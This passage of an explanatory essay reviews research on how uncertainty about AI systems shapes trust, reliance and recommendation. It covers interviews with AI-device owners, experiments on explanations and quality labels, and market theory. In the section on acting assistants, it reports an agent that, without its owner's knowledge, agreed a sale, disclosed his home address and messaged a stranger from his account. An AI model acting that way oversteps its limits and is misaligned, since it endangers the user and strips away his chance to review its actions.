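# How uncertainty about AI systems affects whether people trust, use and recommend them

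## What people are unsure of when they use an AI system

Uncertainty about an AI system is a user's lack of confidence in predicting or explaining what the system does, how good it is, or what it is. Most drivers could not explain a gearbox, but this rarely troubles them because they can predict what the car will do. AI systems are harder to predict. The same product may draft a good letter and then invent a court case in equally fluent prose, and its maker may change it overnight. Researchers in communication, psychology, experimental economics and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) have studied how this uncertainty affects three decisions: how to behave towards a system, whether to rely on it, and whether to recommend it.

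### What early buyers ran into

Joy, Sheehan and Ammari (2026), in *Beyond the Hype*, interviewed nine early adopters of AI personal assistants between mid-2024 and the end of that year. Most owned a Rabbit R1, a pocket-sized device with a push-to-talk button. Two had bought the Humane AI Pin, a screenless device worn on the chest or lapel that projects its display onto the owner's palm. Two used only subscription services: Ohai, which manages calendars, and Docus, which gives medical guidance.

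Rabbit advertised a "Large Action Model" that would observe how people use their apps and then carry out the same tasks itself. Its chief executive demonstrated ride-hailing, food ordering and trip planning on stage. Humane pitched its pin as a replacement for the smartphone. One Rabbit owner expected that he could say he wanted a pizza and the device would order one based on his past orders.

One man who paid $199 for a Rabbit said of its action model, "That technology doesn't even exist." Another owner, an emergency-room nurse, asked his Rabbit to play anything except the Beatles, and it played the Beatles. One buyer returned a Humane pin because its projection often failed in bright light.

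Joy and colleagues sorted these troubles into three kinds of uncertainty. Functional uncertainty is doubt about what the assistant can reliably do. Relational uncertainty is doubt about how to deal with it, including what wording, tone and level of detail it needs. One pin owner admired the hardware but never found a dependable way to give it a command. Metaphysical uncertainty, which others call ontological, is doubt about what sort of thing the assistant is, and so about what to tell it and what to expect it to remember. One man dictated his reflections to the Rabbit on daily walks, hoping for something like a biographer. The device kept a searchable transcript of every walk but didn't use any of it in the next conversation.

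These kinds of uncertainty overlap. When a request fails, users often cannot tell whether they worded it badly or the system lacks the capability, so they don't know whether to rephrase or give up. Not every user feels all three kinds. The most satisfied people in the study had stopped expecting a general assistant and kept the device for one narrow job. One of them, a nurse, recorded his patient encounters on the Rabbit and uploaded the recordings to ChatGPT, which drafted his charts. He said he had never believed the advertising. People who had decided early that the device was a tool worried little about what kind of thing it was.

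Nine interviews cannot show how common these uncertainties are. All nine participants were men who had used voice assistants and chatbots before, and the researchers recruited only people who still owned a device or held a subscription, which left out everyone who had given up altogether. The researchers also refined their themes against an existing scheme by the communication scholars Guzman and Lewis, which already had functional, relational and metaphysical dimensions. The interviews therefore illustrate the three categories well but are weak evidence that there are exactly three.

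Zhang and Xie (2026) classify uncertainty differently in *The fragility of AI companionship*, for which they interviewed 25 people in close relationships with chatbots. They also found ontological uncertainty, but define it more narrowly, as doubt over whether the AI has consciousness, intentions or feelings. They add two kinds that have less to do with the AI itself. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the company, policies and infrastructure behind the system, since the provider may alter, restrict or withdraw it. Normative uncertainty is doubt about whether others accept this way of using AI, and what rules apply to it.

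The Humane pin is a clear example of structural uncertainty. In February 2025, HP agreed to buy Humane's technology and take on its staff for $116 million, Nolan (2025) reported in *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*. Owners learned from a letter dated 18 February that their pins would stop working on the 28th. Calls, messages, AI queries and cloud storage ended, and only the battery display still worked, according to The Decoder's *Humane ends its AI pin in ten days* (2025). An owner who had mastered every gesture and had no functional or relational doubts left would have been no better prepared for the shutdown.

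### When the assistant acts

The Rabbit's failures were mostly harmless because the device did so little. Assistants on sale at the end of 2026 do much more. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Meta's rival agent, Muse, passed 10 million downloads within about two months of its September launch (Reuters, 2026, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*).

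*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, tried using the AI agent Muse to sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, and without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse, still without Robb's knowledge, messaged him from Robb's account to say that Robb was there.

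A chatbot's bad suggestion does no harm until somebody follows it, but Muse acted without giving Robb a chance to review what it was about to do, so any doubts he had could not protect him. The case also adds to functional uncertainty, because users of an agent need to know both what it can do and what it will treat as permitted. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) noted that, days after the event, it was still unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on an authorization Robb had already given. One remedy is to require the user's approval before the agent acts. For example, subscribers in the United States approve a Dot's purchases through a payment feature called ChatGPT Wallet, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026).

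### Unknown odds, and the system's own doubt

Economists divide uncertainty about outcomes into risk, where a person knows the odds, and ambiguity, where the person doesn't. In the textbook example, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the urn with the known mix, whichever colour they have to bet on. Their beliefs about the unknown mix can't explain this, because anyone who thinks that urn is the worse bet for red should think it is the better bet for black, so they seem to dislike not knowing the odds.

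Someone using a tool that has correctly read 900 of 1,000 scans like the patient's faces something close to a risk, because the chance of an error is roughly known. A new assistant with no record on the task leaves its user with ambiguity, and most everyday use of general-purpose chatbots is closer to this case. Chatbots do have accuracy scores, but these come from test questions that may be nothing like the user's own. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) ask what 85% accuracy on MMLU, a standard test for language models, is supposed to mean to an ordinary user.

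Risk and ambiguity both describe the user's uncertainty, which is easy to confuse with the system's own uncertainty about an answer because the same word covers both. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guide for product designers, uses the running example of an app that identifies plants from photographs. If the app's makers state that three quarters of its training examples came from North America, they reduce the user's uncertainty about the system, whereas the label "most likely poison oak" expresses the system's uncertainty about one plant. A botanist who has used the app for years may know how to interpret such a label, but a newcomer who reads "95% sure" cannot tell whether labels like that are right 95 times in 100. Language models make this harder because, as Ibrahim and colleagues observed in 2025, they tend to sound confident by default and do not express uncertainty reliably.

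### Trust, reliance and recommending

Trust is the expectation that a system will serve one's goals in a situation where one is uncertain and could come to harm. Researchers measure this attitude with questionnaires. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires, describes a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short version. Scores on both changed when experimenters varied how trustworthy a system was, and the short version predicted whether people said they intended to rely on the system.

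Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice or handing it the decision. Reliance and trust are separate, and either can occur without the other. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people rely on AI to save time, lighten their workload or just see what it can do. The nurse with the Rabbit did not trust its maker's promises but still used it to record his patient encounters.

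Experimenters usually measure reliance by having participants answer a question alone, showing them the AI's advice, and then letting them revise their answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 worked this way. The crudest measure is the share of final answers that agree with the AI, which also counts people who would have given that answer anyway. A better measure is the switch fraction, which *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) defines as the share of decisions on which users initially disagreed with the AI but then changed to match it.

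Where the answers are numbers, researchers can record how far a person moves as well as whether they move. The usual measure is the weight of advice, for which *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) gives the formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a town has 60 restaurants, the AI suggests 80, and the person settles on 65. The weight of advice is (65 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25, so the person moved a quarter of the way towards the advice. A weight of 0 would mean the person had ignored it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), a weight of 0.5 means averaging one's own figure with the model's, and a weight of 1 means adopting the model's figure.

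The ratio is sometimes undefined or hard to interpret. If the advice equals the first guess, the formula divides by zero. If the AI had suggested 61 and the person had moved from 60 to 65 for some other reason, the result would be a meaningless weight of 5. A person who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight. Researchers therefore trim the data, and how they do this slightly affects the results. For its forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excludes rounds in which the advice and first forecast were less than five units apart, and limits all ratios to the range from 0 to 1. The average weight was 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert.

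Neither number shows whether the participants should have moved that far. If the town has 80 restaurants, a weight of 0.25 is too low, and if it has 60, any movement was a mistake. Researchers can judge this only when they know the right answer. They can then distinguish overreliance, which is following the system when it is wrong, from underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right.

Studies count overreliance in two different ways. Suppose an AI gives a user ten wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. On two of them, the user had already made the same mistake and sticks to it. On three, the user had the right answer but switches to the AI's. On the other five, the user had the right answer and keeps it. The approach that Raees and Papangelis call traditional finds overreliance in five of the ten cases, because five final answers match the AI's wrong ones. A newer approach, which Schemmer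 and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks only at cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's, and finds overreliance in three of eight. The newer figure better reflects how the AI affected the user's judgment. The 22 studies split almost evenly between the two approaches, so two papers that both report "overreliance" may not have measured the same thing.

The designs of the 22 studies also limit what they can show. Twenty tested novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Most measure reliance one interaction at a time, but someone who drafts a report with a chatbot over twenty exchanges may keep an argument, drop a fact and borrow a phrase. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing the user's draft with the final text, or checking later whether the user got what they wanted. The usual design is even less suited to an agent like Muse, which acts before its owner has seen any advice.

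Recommending a system means endorsing it to someone else, and trusting or relying on a system does not determine whether a person will do so. Someone can use a chatbot every day and never mention it to anyone. The easy way to measure recommendation is to ask people how likely they are to recommend the product. A more demanding way is to count what they do, such as sending links, posting reviews or choosing tools for colleagues. People who recommend a system risk their own reputation while someone else bears the consequences of bad advice, and normative uncertainty matters more here than in private use.

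### Three views of what users need

Researchers and designers hold three broad views about how to handle users' uncertainty. The explanation view is that people doubt a system because they do not understand it, so explaining how it works or why it gave an answer will remove the doubt and build trust. A precursor of this view is uncertainty reduction theory, an account of how strangers get to know each other. The quality view is that people need evidence of how well the system performs, and that describing how it works is a poor substitute. The tolerance view is that people can live with a good deal of uncertainty, work around it, and sometimes benefit from it.

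These views lead to different advice in the case of the nurse's Rabbit. A designer who held the explanation view would have told him how the action model worked. One who held the quality view would have given him a list of tasks with the success rate for each. The nurse ignored most of the device and built a routine around the part that worked, which is roughly what the tolerance view predicts.

The views conflict on several points that researchers can test. They differ on whether uncertainty itself keeps people from relying on AI, and on whether explanations help users tell good advice from bad or only make them feel better. They also differ on whether a system should state how unsure it is of an answer, and on whether users must decide what kind of thing it is before they can be comfortable dealing with it. Each view also has a different explanation for why someone would recommend a system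 they do not fully understand.

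## The view that explaining the system removes doubt and builds trust

Researchers who hold the explanation view took much of their psychology from studies of people meeting for the first time. One source was uncertainty reduction theory, set out by Charles Berger and Richard Calabrese in 1975 and summarised in AURA Lab's *Uncertainty Reduction Theory*. Berger and Calabrese argued that people are uncomfortable dealing with someone whose attitudes and behaviour they cannot predict or explain, so they look for information. Two students who share a lab table, for example, start by asking about each other's courses and home towns. As people learn more about a stranger, the stranger becomes more predictable, and they tend to open up and like the stranger more.

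### What the theory predicts

Berger and Calabrese stated the theory as seven axioms, each linking uncertainty to one other variable: how much people talk, how much nonverbal warmth they show, how much information they seek, how much they disclose, how closely they match each other's disclosures, how similar they are, and how much they like each other. Four of these apply easily to AI. When people are more uncertain, they seek more information, disclose less and like the other party less, while similarity reduces their uncertainty. These axioms predict that a new chatbot user will ask many questions, share little private information and feel rather cool towards the chatbot. These effects should weaken as the chatbot becomes familiar, or sooner if it seems to think like the user.

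They deduced 21 theorems from the seven axioms, one for each pair of variables (7 × 6 ÷ 2 = 21). Some of the theorems are odd. For example, if uncertain people ask more questions and also like the other person less, then people should ask the most questions of those they like least. Kathy Kellermann and Rodney Reynolds found in 1990 that people seek information mainly when they expect to meet the other person again or find them rewarding. The deduction was also unreliable. If uncertainty has a correlation of 0.5 with question-asking and −0.5 with liking, the correlation between question-asking and liking could lie anywhere from −1 to 0.5, so it might well be positive.

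On this view, explanations lower uncertainty about an AI system, and lower uncertainty raises trust. Even if both are true, explanations may do little for trust overall, either because the effects are weak or because explanations also lower trust in some other way.

People use three strategies to gather information about strangers, and each has a counterpart with AI. The passive strategy is to observe without getting involved, for instance by watching a colleague use a coding assistant. The active strategy is to set up a situation and see what happens, or to ask third parties, for instance by reading reviews of an AI device before buying it or asking a friend who owns one. The interactive strategy is to question the other party directly, as when a user types "what can you do?" into a new chatbot.

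Asking a chatbot directly about its abilities works less well than asking a lab partner, because the chatbot may describe them wrongly and just as fluently as it writes everything else. But a chatbot's maker can explain how it works, and people who hold the explanation view want the maker to do so.

*Trust in AI* (Aquilino, Bisconti and Marchetti, 2023) makes this case for medicine. Patients still prefer human doctors even where AI does as well or better at prevention, diagnosis and treatment, and the paper suggests that novelty may be one reason. People have a basic wish to be competent in their surroundings, called effectance motivation, and a machine they cannot predict frustrates it. Knowing something about how the machine works would let them anticipate what it will do, so they should trust it more. *AI algorithm transparency, pipelines for trust not prisms* (Park and Young Yoon, 2025)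 proposes a similar model for companies, which should build trust more on what people know about an AI system than on reputation.

This view is appealing partly because it takes doubt seriously. A patient who has no idea how a machine reached a diagnosis has a decent reason to hesitate. On this view, the right response is to explain to her how the machine reached it, rather than to give the machine a friendly voice, as an advertiser might.

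### Liu's test of the theory on AI

Liu (2021), in *In AI We Trust?*, tested the theory on 491 people who used a website that purported to be a decision-making AI. The experiment varied three things, which gave twelve groups of about 41 people each:

- The rules: people had written them, or the machine had learned them from data.
- The explanation: none, a real one, or a placebic one, which has the form of an explanation but carries no information.
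- The task: detecting fake news or assessing personality.

Participants felt less social presence, the sense of dealing with somebody, when the machine had supposedly learned its own rules rather than been given them. Lower social presence increased their uncertainty and lowered their trust. Aquilino and colleagues suggest that a system that seems humanlike is easier to predict because people can imagine how a human mind would decide. A person might well have thought of the rule "be suspicious of articles that name no sources", but a learned rule might be a weighting of thousands of word patterns that no editor would recognise. Their explanation is close to the axiom about similarity.

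Explanations lowered uncertainty and raised trust, as the theory predicts, but through different mechanisms for AI that follows hand-written rules and AI that learns from data. A designer therefore cannot assume that what reassures people about a rule-based tax program will work the same way for a language model.

Liu measured uncertainty with six questions from a scale that Clatterbuck published in 1979 for people who had just met. Aquilino and colleagues reprint the questions and plan to use them too. One asks, "How confident were you in predicting the system's judgments?" Another asks how well users feel they know the system. Liu's result is limited because none of the questions makes the user predict an actual judgment, so a user who is confident but wrong about the system scores as having little uncertainty. A placebic explanation cannot help anyone predict the system's judgments, but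 it could still improve these scores, which makes the placebic groups a useful part of the design. The scores don't measure whether explanations also improve people's decisions, and that is a question for other experiments.

### Explaining a companion chatbot

Liu studied a website that made decisions, while Xu, Bradford and Garg (2023), in *Transparency Enhances Positive Perceptions of Social Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether an explanation also helps with a chatbot that offers company. Some researchers had suspected that mystery is part of such a chatbot's appeal. The study recruited 914 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them videos of three text conversations between a user called Casey and a chatbot called Neo.

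The researchers chose conversations likely to provoke a reaction, drawing on their own months of chatting with two commercial companion apps. In one, Neo chats about the beach and then tells Casey, "I can see what you see. I'm always with you." In another, Casey misses her dead grandmother, and Neo offers a hug that makes her feel worse.

About half of the viewers who knew Neo was a chatbot first read a plain-language explanation of how it worked. According to the explanation, Neo had learned the patterns of human language from a huge amount of data, had learned which words and emojis signal which emotions, and remembered things Casey mentioned, such as hobbies, to personalise its replies. The researchers introduced Neo to some of these viewers as an "AI friend" and to others as a chatbot app, but the label made no detectable difference. A fifth group believed that Neo was a person.

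Viewers who read the explanation found Neo slightly less creepy, liked it slightly more and thought it slightly more socially intelligent. On a four-point scale, average creepiness fell from 2.63 to about 2.51 and liking rose from 2.98 to about 3.09. The explanation accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in each of the three scores. It had no detectable effect on whether Neo seemed to have opinions and a will of its own (agency).

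The researchers also asked viewers how well they understood how Neo worked. The explanation had a much larger effect here, raising scores from about 15 to 16.7 out of 20. The reported test statistic implies that it accounted for about 8% of the variation. So the explanation made people feel that they understood the chatbot, but did much less to change how they felt about it. Two of the creepiness questions, on whether Neo seemed unpredictable and whether its purpose was hard to tell, came closest to the theory's idea of uncertainty. The explanation accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in the answers to those questions.

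The creepiness result may also partly reflect privacy promises in the explanation. These included promises that Neo stored what it learned on a secured computer, recorded no sensitive information and took nothing from Casey's social networks or phone location. Three of the seven creepiness questions asked whether Neo had bad intentions, was stalking Casey's information or was watching Casey. A viewer who believed the promises would score lower on these questions without understanding anything about language models.

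The explanation made Neo seem more intelligent, especially to people who knew little about AI, perhaps because the text made the chatbot sound sophisticated. Xu and colleagues had expected the opposite. However, participants only watched the chatbot and did not use it, and more than half said they worked in jobs related to computing or AI. The study also did not measure trust, so it supports only the claim that explaining a system makes people like it more.

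### Telling buyers that the machine learned from people

Liu found that machine-learned rules feel less human and so leave people more uncertain. An obvious remedy is to tell people that the training data came from humans. Dharmaputri, Nyilasy and colleagues (2026) tried this in four experiments between November 2022 and October 2023, reported in *The effects of human training data (HTD) explanation on purchase intention*.

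The researchers expected this to work somewhat like contagion. People pay high prices for a celebrity's belongings, apparently because they feel that the objects carry something of their owner. Buyers might likewise feel that a machine that learned from people had absorbed some human essence. To measure this, the researchers showed participants pairs of circles labelled "Human" and "AI" that overlapped by different amounts, and asked which pair best described the system.

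In the first experiment, 195 people imagined crossing a road as a self-driving car drove straight at them. One group read that the car's AI had learned from how millions of real drivers would react, and the other read nothing about its training. The first group averaged 3.72 on a seven-point scale when asked whether they would buy a car with this system, and the second averaged 3.21. Dharmaputri and colleagues report a p-value of .029, but this matches a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about .057, slightly above the usual .05 threshold. The evidence of a difference was stronger after they adjusted for gender and existing attitudes to AI.

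The second experiment repeated the first with more people, and the difference almost disappeared. In the third, marketing students considered ready-made meals that an AI system had developed. Those who read that the system had learned from millions of people's tastes were not measurably more willing to buy the meals than the rest.

| Experiment | Participants | Buying intention with the statement | Without it | Difference in standard deviations |
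|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 195 | 3.72 | 3.21 | 0.27 |
| Self-driving car, repeated | 298 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 0.03 |
| Ready-made meals | 273 | 4.67 | 4.54 | 0.09 |

The three differences average about 0.12 standard deviations when weighted by sample size. This means a randomly chosen buyer who had read the statement would be keener than a randomly chosen buyer who hadn't about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups didn't differ.

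People in the first experiment also rated how likely the car was to stop in time, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 69 with the statement and 68 without it, so the statement did not change what people expected the car to do. It may have made them surer of their guess, but the researchers did not ask about that. In the second and third experiments, people who read the statement saw more human essence in the AI, and people who saw more human essence were keener to buy. Yet buying intentions hardly differed between those who read the statement and those who did not.

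Dharmaputri and colleagues wondered whether the statement attracted some buyers and put off others. In the fourth experiment, 376 people considered companion robots for their ageing parents' care home. Some read that the robots had learned from how real care workers do their jobs, and the others read that the robots had learned from best practice in aged care. The version about real workers seemed to lower willingness to use the robots among people who already trusted AI almost completely (above 8.2 on a nine-point scale), though the researchers acknowledge that the evidence is thin. Unlike in the earlier comparisons, both groups received an explanation, so the result may simply reflect some people's preference for a care robot that learned from best practice.

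### When information is unwelcome

Berger and Calabrese were writing about people, who have intentions and can decide to be friendly or to confide in someone who has confided in them. Software has no obvious equivalent, so the axioms about warmth and reciprocity are hard to apply to it. A wary person also wants to know a stranger's motives, and with a chatbot that question is mostly about the company behind it. A description of how the model learned language does not answer it, though the privacy promises in Xu's explanation came closer.

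Defenders can reply that the core of the theory doesn't require the other party to have intentions. People want to predict and explain whatever they depend on, and Liu got the results the theory predicts with an AI system in place of the stranger. This reply is fair as far as prediction goes. But uncertainty stayed low in Liu's experiment partly because users felt they were dealing with somebody, so they may still have thought of the system as a partner.

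Michael Sunnafrank raised a more damaging objection in 1986. He argued that people at a first meeting try to work out whether the relationship will be good for them, and that they reduce uncertainty only to find that out. If what they learn is bad, they become more certain and like the other person less. Similarly, a patient who learns that a medical chatbot got its knowledge from discussion forums can predict it better but has good reason to trust it less. Owners of the Humane pin became certain about its future when they read that it would stop working on 28 February, but this gave them no reason to trust it more.

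Yu and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Transparency and Employees’ Trust*, found that employees who saw an AI system as more transparent also thought it more effective, which raised their trust, but felt more discomfort, which lowered it. The balance between these effects could vary from system to system, which Yu and Li think partly explains why earlier studies disagreed. *Employees’ Appraisals and Trust of Artificial Intelligences’ Transparency and Opacity* describes the conflicting results. Some researchers found that transparency raised trust, others that it made no difference, as with a system that recommended artworks, and others that trust rose with moderate transparency but fell with more.

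Aquilino and colleagues, who defend this view, predict that a moderate amount of information will build the most trust, because it reduces uncertainty without overloading the user. Unless researchers define "moderate" in advance, they can explain away any failed prediction by saying that they gave too much information or too little. Aquilino and colleagues do define it, fixing the amounts at 25%, 50% and 100% of the available information. However, that information includes the system's success rate as well as how it works, so if trust rises, they won't know whether people responded to the explanation or to the success rate.

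A better reply to Sunnafrank is that an explanation doesn't always have to raise trust. In a Penn State report on research into showing users a system's training data, S. Shyam Sundar, who directs the university's Center for Socially Responsible Artificial Intelligence, wanted designs that "inform users and make them think" instead of persuading them to trust blindly. By that standard, an explanation succeeds if it leads a patient to stop using the chatbot trained on forum posts.

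*Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, a randomised trial with surgical patients, gives this version of the view some support. One group had a structured conversation about AI-related information, in which patients were told that such information may be general or uncertain and which professionals were responsible for interpreting it. The other group had a supportive conversation without this content. The first group was less uncertain, by 2.5 standard deviations, and trusted their clinical team more. An effect on uncertainty that large probably means that the questionnaire asked about exactly what the conversation had covered. The patients' trust was also in the clinicians, who, unlike on-screen text, could be held responsible for the AI.

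So the defensible version of this view is that honest explanations reduce doubt, and that trust then rises or falls depending on what people learn. Neither Xu nor Dharmaputri tested whether explanations can lower trust, since their texts made the systems sound capable or humanlike. Xu and colleagues cite one experiment with a less flattering text, in which Van Straten and colleagues told eight- and nine-year-olds that a robot lacked human intelligence and social understanding, and the children liked it less.

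## The view that users need evidence of quality

A patient could read an honest account of how a medical chatbot works and still not know how often it is right. People who hold the quality view think this is the uncertainty that matters, so they would give her test results, a quality label or a track record. Most people take aspirin without knowing how it relieves pain, because it has worked before and a regulator has approved it.

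*Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a paper on AI fact-checking in health, cites studies in which people trusted algorithmic recommendations without learning anything about how the algorithm worked. Those studies suggest that people can do without explanations, but they don't suggest that evidence of quality would serve people better. The main argument for that claim comes from economics.

### Used cars and AI products

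The economist Akerlof (1970) argued in *The Market for "Lemons"* that nearly new cars sell for so much less than new ones because buyers cannot tell whether a used car is good or a "lemon" (American slang for a bad one), while owners soon find out. Good and bad used cars therefore sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them, and most of the cars left on sale are lemons.

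Akerlof showed that trade can stop altogether when buyers can't judge the quality of individual cars. Suppose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. Cutting the price doesn't help, because at any price p up to 2, the average quality on offer is p/2, which is worth only 0.75p to a buyer. At higher prices every owner sells, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer.

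Much of this carries over to AI products. A developer has usually tested a system far more than any buyer can, and an unreliable system may produce text as fluent as a reliable one does. A company that spends a year making its assistant more accurate will gain little if buyers judge it by their experience of AI in general. Akerlof argued that in any market where buyers judge by an average, most of the reward for good quality goes to the sellers as a group.

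AI advice can be harder to judge than a used car, because a car's owner eventually learns how good it is. Economists call something a credence good if buyers often cannot judge its quality even after using it, as with car repairs. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024) cites field experiments in which garages did too little about 75% of the time. Similarly, someone who follows a chatbot's medical advice and recovers may not know whether the advice helped, since she might have recovered anyway.

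Akerlof listed guarantees, licences and brand names among the institutions that reduce this kind of uncertainty. A brand lets buyers retaliate by refusing to buy from it again. That threat was weak for the Humane pin, whose maker sold its technology and shut the product down.

Sellers can also publish their own test results. In theory, if buyers can verify the results and publishing is free, nearly every seller will do so. The seller with the best results publishes first, buyers then think less of those who haven't published, so the next best publishes too, and so on down to the worst. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, point out that this often fails in practice because sellers publish flattering results and withhold the rest. Their review of other markets suggests that compulsory disclosure can help. For example, restaurants improved their hygiene when customers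 could easily see their grades. But public report cards in healthcare also led some providers to be selective about which patients they treated, and an AI developer could similarly tune a system to do well on the test.

### How an incomplete label can help

A label can be useful even if it misses many of the bad products. Suppose, using invented numbers, that good AI systems are right 90% of the time, poor ones 50%, and a user working alone 70%. If six of the ten systems on offer are poor and she picks one at random, it will be right on average 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66% of the time, so she would do better working alone.

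Now suppose a label identifies three of the six poor systems. Of the seven that remain, four are good, and one picked at random is right (4 × 90% + 3 × 50%) ÷ 7 ≈ 73% of the time. Delegating is now worthwhile, although the user still can't be sure that any particular system is good and doesn't know how any of them work.

The label's benefit depends on how accurate the user is without help and on how many of the systems are poor. Someone who is right 75% of the time unaided would still do better ignoring all ten systems. If nine of the ten were poor and the label exposed six of them, a system picked at random from the remaining four would be right only 60% of the time.

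### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

Erlei and colleagues tested this reasoning on 330 people from Prolific, an online panel. Each person made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they either answered themselves or chose one of ten simulated AI systems to answer for them. A right answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence, and a wrong one earned nothing. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%.

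Participants found out after every round whether the submitted answer was right. Ten new systems then replaced the old ones, so nobody could find a good system and stick with it.

Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor. The researchers told participants that this number would stay the same but not what it was. In the no-disclosure condition, participants saw only the systems' names, so they faced ambiguity rather than risk. In the partial-disclosure condition, they also saw an accuracy score of roughly 65% or 90% for each system. All the good systems and a third of the poor ones had the high score, much like products that do well on a benchmark but badly in use. Each of the six combinations of disclosure condition and number of poor systems had 50 participants.

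Another 30 people saw nine poor systems and one good one, with full disclosure. They also saw a data-quality rating, which distinguished the good system from the poor ones with high scores.

The researchers compared people's choices with those of someone who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises average earnings. If λ is the share of poor systems and β is the share of poor systems with a high score, then:

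chance that a high-scoring system is good = (1 − λ) ÷ [(1 − λ) + λβ]

If six in ten systems are poor, the chance that a high-scoring system is good is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × ⅓) = ⅔. A high-scoring system is then right ⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 15% = 65% of the time. The researchers assumed that people working alone would be right 55% of the time and so earn 16.5 coins per decision. The table compares the earnings from delegating with that figure.

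| Poor systems in ten | Right answers from a random system | Gain or loss in coins per decision | Right answers from a high-scoring system | Gain or loss in coins per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | +3.8 | 80.6% | +7.7 |
| 6 | 45% | −3.0 | 65% | +3.0 |
| 9 | 22.5% | −9.8 | 33.8% | −6.4 |

These figures are calculated from the accuracies that Erlei and colleagues state. Their own payoff table differs by up to 1.5 coins in some cells, but it shows delegating to be profitable in the same cases. With six poor systems, delegating should be profitable only with the scores. With nine, it is profitable only under full disclosure, where it gains 10.5 coins per decision.

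### Better choices, but no more delegation

The accuracy scores helped people choose. Without them, participants picked poor systems about as often as chance would predict. Seeing the scores raised earnings on each ten-round task by 36 coins when three systems were poor and by 24 coins when six were, or about 1.2 and 0.8 more right answers. When nine were poor, the gain was only 8 coins, which could easily be due to chance.

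The scores had no detectable effect on how often people delegated, and they did not increase the share of people who made the choice with the higher expected payoff. Across the conditions with and without scores, participants delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were poor, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. This drop was not nearly large enough, because with nine poor systems, delegating lowered the average participant's expected payoff even when scores were shown.

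Erlei and colleagues also conclude that people used the scores less well as poor systems became more common. They report that participants chose a poor system 15 percentage points too often when six of the ten systems were poor and 55 points too often when nine were. These figures seem to rest on a mistaken benchmark. Picking at random among the high scorers would give a poor system 33% of the time in the first case and 75% in the second, and nobody can exceed 75% by 55 points. The researchers seem to have used 20% and 30% instead, the shares of all ten systems that were poor but had high scores. If so, participants chose poor systems about 35% and 85% of the time, which is close to the best they could do when six were poor and 10 points worse than the best when nine were. The scores stopped helping mainly because only one of the ten systems was good.

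Surprisingly, participants given full disclosure delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time and almost always avoided the poor ones when they delegated. They still earned 91 coins more per task than people with no disclosure, or about three more right answers out of ten. But they earned an average of 147 fewer coins over the 30 rounds than they would have by delegating everything, which implies that they were right only about half the time when they answered alone.

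Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted the systems. The experiment does not show which of these reasons applied, and only 30 people were in this condition. Professionals can make a similar mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and the predictions did not improve their performance on average.

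This result only partly supports the quality view. Evidence of quality improved people's choices and earnings, even when it was incomplete, but people still did not always delegate when they should have. The experiment may also exaggerate how much labels help. A system that is right 15% of the time on a yes-or-no question does much worse than a coin toss, and few real products are that bad. Real test results are also less trustworthy than these scores, which were misleading at a fixed rate that the researchers had made public.

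The decisive information under full disclosure was about training data, and a defender of the explanation view could fairly point out that this is a fact about how a system was made. But participants received it as a simple rating of high or low, which they could use without understanding why good data makes a system reliable.

### Why a supervisor may never find out

If labels are missing or unreliable, people might still learn how good a system is by using it. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, built a mathematical model of when this fails. In their example, a doctor uses a machine's advice to decide whether to biopsy each patient. She doesn't know whether the machine is better than she is, and she updates her belief with Bayes' rule as results come in. Because the stakes are high, she does what seems best for each patient and never orders a biopsy just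 to test the machine. She learns whether the machine was right only when she orders a biopsy.

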